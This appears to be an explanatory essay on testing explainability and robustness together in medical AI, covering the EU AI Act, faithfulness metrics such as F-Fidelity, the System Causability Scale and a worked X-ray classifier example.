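Suppose a company sells an X-ray classifier in Europe after August 2028. It tests the diagnoses against PGD attacks and on X-rays from five hospitals, and reports the results in the instructions. It supplies heat maps, explains what their colours mean, warns doctors about automation bias, and lets them override the system. It never tests the heat maps under attack or on X-rays from a new hospital.

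On a narrow reading of Articles 13 to 15, the company could have complied, even if an attack or a new scanner would make its maps misleading.

A regulator's best reply may be that the instructions must also disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that may put health at risk. Researchers have published attacks on heat maps since 2017, so the company would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But it might meet this duty by warning that the maps can be wrong, without changing the maps the radiologist uses.

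## How should the two be assessed together?

On a narrow reading of the AI Act, a company could test its X-ray classifier's diagnoses thoroughly but barely test its heat maps. A joint assessment would test the diagnoses, the heat maps and the doctors' decisions on the same kinds of X-ray, including ones altered to fool the classifier and ones from a new hospital. Researchers have worked out parts of such an assessment but haven't agreed on a standard. The measurements also depend on one another, because a fragile model can distort a test of its explanations.

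### Setting priorities first

Cresswell considers explainability and robustness alongside fairness, privacy and uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how unsure a model is about its output. Researchers usually improve one or two of these properties and rarely check the rest. Cresswell examined all ten pairs in both directions and found at least one harmful effect each time. He concludes that developers can't make a system trustworthy by adding a separate fix for each property, and advises them to take six steps:

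1. Before building the model, list the properties that matter for the application and rank them, with the help of users and the people whom the system will affect.
2. Choose a measure for each property and automate the tests where possible.
3. Work out how the planned techniques could help or harm other properties.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.
5. After adding a technique, measure its effect on every property, not just on accuracy.
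6. When properties conflict, use the ranking to decide on a compromise.

A team that adds adversarial training to an X-ray classifier would therefore have to test the classifier's heat maps again. The ranking is harder to use, because it doesn't specify how much of one property the team may give up for another. A hospital that ranks accuracy above robustness might still accept losing one point of accuracy to gain 30 points under attack. It would help to also set minimum values, such as 90 percent accuracy on familiar X-rays and 70 percent under attack, and use the ranking to choose between models that meet them.

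Cresswell asks researchers for shared benchmarks that report several properties at once, so that nobody can leave out an unfavourable result. He also wants theorists to prove which combinations are impossible, as Fokkema and colleagues did for advice that is both continuous and always useful. For future work he suggests multi-objective optimisation, which looks for models that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. This would discard a classifier with 90 percent accuracy normally and 60 percent under attack if another scored 91 and 65. It would keep a classifier that scored 93 and 50, and someone would have to choose between that one and the one that scored 91 and 65.

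Some developers may object that all this reduces accuracy, and that an inaccurate model is useless however fair or robust it is. Cresswell agrees that usefulness comes first, but replies that a model is useful only once someone deploys it, and deployment requires compliance with laws on fairness, privacy and other matters. This reply is weaker for explainability and robustness together, because the law hardly requires anyone to test the combination. He says that if some conflicts are unavoidable, researchers should identify them and developers should manage them. He answers those who find the whole task unrealistic by saying that his steps don't require developers to optimise everything at once.

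Cresswell searched only for harmful interactions, and he argues that finding them in every direction, with so few techniques for each property, suggests that they are pervasive. But that finding requires only one example per direction, and most combinations of techniques could still be harmless or helpful. The examples in which explainability harms robustness are all attacks on explanations, and none shows that explaining a diagnosis makes the diagnosis itself easier to attack. In the other direction, Cresswell accepts that adversarial training often makes image features easier to interpret, and the harm he describes concerns other kinds of data. A hospital that read only about the harms might reject a method that would improve its heat maps.

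### What people can contribute

Tocchetti and colleagues, whose survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, argue that research on robustness has neglected the knowledge that people can provide. The search for their 2022 preprint ended in July of that year, so the gaps it describes are those of an earlier period. Work on images far outnumbered work on other data, and few studies examined how methods for robustness affect explanations. The preprint proposes several tasks for people:

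- Experts describe the changes that a model is likely to meet in use, such as a new scanner, and judge whether artificial versions look realistic.
- The people who label the training data record their reasons and how sure they are, and developers use this information in training.
- Experts say which features a good model should use, and developers compare these with the features their model does use.
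- A person takes over when the model declines to decide a case.

The comparison of features connects explainability most directly with robustness. Tocchetti and colleagues hope that it will help developers estimate how a model would perform on data they can't obtain. The method assumes that features people expect are more robust, but an expert might reject an unfamiliar but genuine sign of disease. It also needs explanations that name the feature, since a heat map highlighting the lungs could reflect signs of either pneumonia or old age.

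If the model can decline cases, the assessment has to include how many it declines. A classifier that correctly labels 95 percent of the X-rays it decides may save little work if it refers 40 percent of all X-rays to a radiologist.

*Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (Finzel, 2025) gives the expert a more active role. Finzel's framework links an opaque network to a second, readable model that expresses the network's decisions as logical rules. The rules can describe relations that a heat map can't, such as healthy tissue that counts as part of a tumour because cancer surrounds it. A doctor can ask the system for reasons or comparable cases. If the doctor corrects a mistake in a rule, the system turns the correction into a constraint, which developers can use to change the network.

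Finzel recommends three kinds of measure: those that need no human judgement, such as faithfulness and stability; those that record how well people understand an explanation; and those that record how well the person and the system work together on a real task. She also recommends changing or attacking the inputs to see whether both the predictions and the explanations stay consistent. A review that Finzel cites found tests with people in fewer than 1 percent of 8,254 papers on explainable AI.

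Researchers have tested the parts of Finzel's framework separately, but only partly together. In experiments on image classifiers, removing the concepts that appeared in the rules made the networks much less accurate, which is evidence that the rules were faithful. Bird experts found rules and pictures together more useful than either alone for telling similar species apart, though other experts' descriptions could seem even more useful. These results don't show that a corrected network is more robust on new data. Finzel also warns that someone must check the corrections, because they can introduce new biases.

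### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and two colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020 as a quick way for users to rate explanations. They adapted it from a common questionnaire about usability. The user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

1. The data included the relevant causal factors in enough detail.
2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work.
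3. I could change the level of detail.
4. I needed no help to understand the explanations.
5. The explanations helped me to understand causes.
6. I could combine the explanations with what I already knew.
7. I found no inconsistencies between explanations.
8. Most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations.
9. I needed no further references, such as medical guidelines.
10. The explanations arrived quickly enough.

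The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1. If a doctor rates eight statements 4 and two statements 3, the score is 38/50, or 0.76. Because all statements count equally, the score can hide a serious fault. An explanation that gets a 1 for helping the doctor to understand causes and a 5 for everything else still scores 0.92.

Holzinger's team demonstrated the scale with a doctor's ratings of a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease. The example shows how to calculate a score, but not whether the scale measures causal understanding. To validate it, researchers would have to show, for example, that doctors who give high ratings are better at predicting how the classifier's answer would change if a pale patch disappeared from the lung.

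Even a validated scale wouldn't measure faithfulness, because it records only the user's impressions. A doctor could rate the vendor's software 5 on all ten statements, including the one about inconsistencies, even though it shows every patient the same map. People also misjudge their own understanding, as the ophthalmologists in Din's review did. The scale is still useful for finding explanations that doctors can't use, as long as a separate test checks whether the explanations are faithful.

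### Why a fragile model distorts the test

One version of the deletion test measures how much accuracy falls:

removal score = average of [ 1 if the original answer is right − 1 if the answer after removal is right ]

Testing an explanation map by blanking the patches it marks as important can mislead when the model is fragile. An X-ray with black patches looks like nothing in the training data, so a fragile model may fail on it whatever the patches cover. Suppose a robust classifier and a fragile one are both 90 percent accurate, and each has one faithful map and one random map. Blanking the patches marked by the faithful map lowers the accuracy of both classifiers to 50 percent. Blanking those marked by the random map lowers it to 88 percent for the robust classifier and 55 percent for the fragile one. The faithful map therefore beats the random one by 38 points for the robust classifier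 but by only 5 for the fragile one, although both faithful maps are equally good.

An older remedy, RemOve And Retrain (unrelated to the recourse method ROAR), trains a new model on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. But the shape of the removed part can still reveal the label, a weakness that DiffROAR shares. RemOve And Retrain also requires a new round of training for each explanation method.

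Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, propose a different correction in two steps:

1. Take a copy of the model and continue its training on images from which a random part is missing, up to a fixed share β of the image. The copy learns to cope with gaps, and no explanation influences where the gaps are.
2. Test each explanation on this copy by removing a random selection of the highlighted patches, never more than the share β. A matching test removes patches from the rest of the image.

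Suppose an X-ray has 200 patches, an explanation highlights 80, and the tester wants to remove half of those 80. With β at 10 percent, the limit is 20 patches, so the test removes 20 highlighted patches instead of 40. The tester repeats this with different random selections and averages the scores. Because of the limit, the copy is never tested on images with more patches missing than its training images had.

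To check the method, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations with a known ranking. They took maps from established methods and added increasing amounts of noise, assuming that more noise makes a map less faithful. They then compared each test's ranking with the known order. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means a reversed order. "Partial removal" is an earlier method that removes random selections without the extra training.

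| Images or data, explanation method and test | Plain removal | Retraining | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, Grad-CAM, deleting | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad Squared, deleting | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM, deleting | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensor data, integrated gradients, keeping | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

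With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, the three older tests tended to rank noisier maps higher, and only F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. In two of the four rows, partial removal did as well without extra training. On short film reviews, however, even plain removal recovered the correct order.

In these experiments, F-Fidelity detected added noise, which is easier to detect than a clean-looking map that is wrong. It also tests a copy of the model that has had extra training, not the model in use. If the original classifier relies on the corner mark, training with gaps may teach the copy to rely more on the lungs. A map that correctly showed the original's dependence on the mark could then get a poor score. A hospital could reduce this risk by checking how often the copy and the original give different answers.

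The formula can also penalize a correct map on attacked or shifted data, because it compares the model's answers with the true diagnosis. Suppose the mark makes the classifier report pneumonia in a healthy patient, the map highlights the mark, and blanking it corrects the answer. The mark did cause the mistake, yet the map scores −1 for that X-ray. When many answers are wrong, it is better to count how often removing the highlighted part changes the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

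### When the explanation ought to change

An explanation is stable if it stays the same after a small change to the input. But in the test that Manna and Sett call adversarial sensitivity, the explanation should change if the model's answer flips. An assessor therefore has to know whether the answer flipped before judging a changed explanation good or bad.

Manna and Sett tested BERT and a smaller version of it with three attacks, which swapped words for close synonyms, altered characters, or changed details such as names and places. They then compared six explanation methods by how much each one's ranking of the words changed, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. For BERT on film reviews, LIME scored between 0.74 and 0.86, integrated gradients between 0.52 and 0.55, and the plain gradient between 0.04 and 0.18. The attack on names and places rarely succeeded, so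 its results come from fewer texts.

The deletion test ranked the explanation methods very differently from adversarial sensitivity. On tweets that BERT classified as hateful or harmless, the plain gradient scored 0.78 for deletion, while a version that multiplies each gradient by the input scored 0.21. For adversarial sensitivity, the plain gradient scored at most 0.17 and the multiplied version at least 0.71. Manna and Sett consider such conflicts a reason to distrust the deletion test.

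But their own measure can give a high score to a change that has little to do with faithfulness. In the earlier three-word example, a synonym lowered one contribution slightly and the answer became "negative". If the explanation then scores the words by their support for "negative", the word scores go from 2.0, 1.0 and −2.9 to −1.8, −1.0 and 2.9. The ranking reverses completely and gets a perfect 1, although the classifier uses the words almost exactly as before. This effect should be strongest when there are only two possible answers. Manna and Sett found lower scores for every method except the plain gradient on a set of news articles with more than two categories, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it.

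Attacks change few of a robust model's answers, which leaves few cases to study, as in the tests that plant hints. A comparison of two models should therefore report how many attacks succeeded against each.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented figures. A hospital tests a classifier that answers "pneumonia" or "normal" on familiar X-rays, on copies of them altered to fool it, and on X-rays from another hospital. Doctors working alone would diagnose 80 percent of each set correctly.

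| Measure | Familiar X-rays | Attacked X-rays | Another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| Faithfulness | 30 points | 12 points | 31 points |
| Stability | 85% | 35% | 84% |
| Right answers that doctors accept | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Wrong answers that doctors accept | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Accuracy of doctors with the model | 90% | 72% | 79% |

Faithfulness here is how much more often the model's answer changes when the tester blanks highlighted patches rather than the same number of random ones. Stability is the share of highlighted patches that stay highlighted after a small change to the X-ray that doesn't change the model's answer. That small change is random noise for the familiar and outside X-rays and a deliberate attack on the map for the attacked ones. The last row uses the earlier formula for a person working with a model, which gives 0.92 × 0.95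 + 0.08 × 0.30, or about 0.90, on familiar X-rays.

A hospital that saw only the first column of figures would buy the system, because it raises the doctors' accuracy by ten points. Under attack, the system makes them less accurate than they would be without it. Both the diagnoses and the maps are easy to manipulate, so the developers would have to work on both the model and the explanation method.

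At the other hospital, the maps are just as faithful and stable, but the doctors still accept three-quarters of the wrong answers. Measuring only faithfulness and stability would not have revealed this problem, and improving the maps would probably achieve little. If the maps already show that the classifier relies on a corner mark, developers could use them to find the fault and retrain the classifier. The hospital could also ask doctors to form an opinion before seeing the model's answer, which helped in the experiment on apartment prices.

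Measuring the doctors' decisions is the most expensive part. If the model is 92 percent accurate on familiar X-rays, the hospital needs about 1,250 of them to obtain 100 wrong answers. It could show the doctors a larger share of wrong answers, but they might then be more suspicious than they would be at work. The hospital also needs a comparison group of doctors who see the same predictions without the maps.

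### The European innovation challenge

The European Union has tried to encourage shared tests by offering prizes. CORDIS's *Open innovation*, an entry in the EU's research database, describes a call for at least three competitions on themes that included explainability and robustness. The organisers were to define methods of evaluation and compare the entrants' solutions. The call had a budget of 4 million euros, at least half of it for prizes, according to slides from EKT, a Greek research information centre. Research teams funded under a related call, CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, were expected to take part in the challenge on these two properties.

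AI-BOOST, an EU prize programme with closely matching aims, seems to have grown out of the first call. AIoDP's *AI-BOOST* gives its dates as September 2023 to February 2027. The winners of its first competition had to develop a large model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. LUMI, the operator of one of the supercomputers they used, says that four start-ups shared 1 million euros and 8 million hours of computing time. Zabala describes a later round that offers prizes for generative AI in farming, industrial engineering, healthcare and autonomous mobility.

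These competitions may produce useful systems, but none appears to have produced a public benchmark that scores explanations and robustness together. In June 2026, HaDEA, the EU agency that manages some of the wider programme's research projects, announced a workshop for six of them on turning the principles of trustworthy AI into practical methods. One of the six, AIXPERT, is developing a platform for explainable and accountable AI systems.
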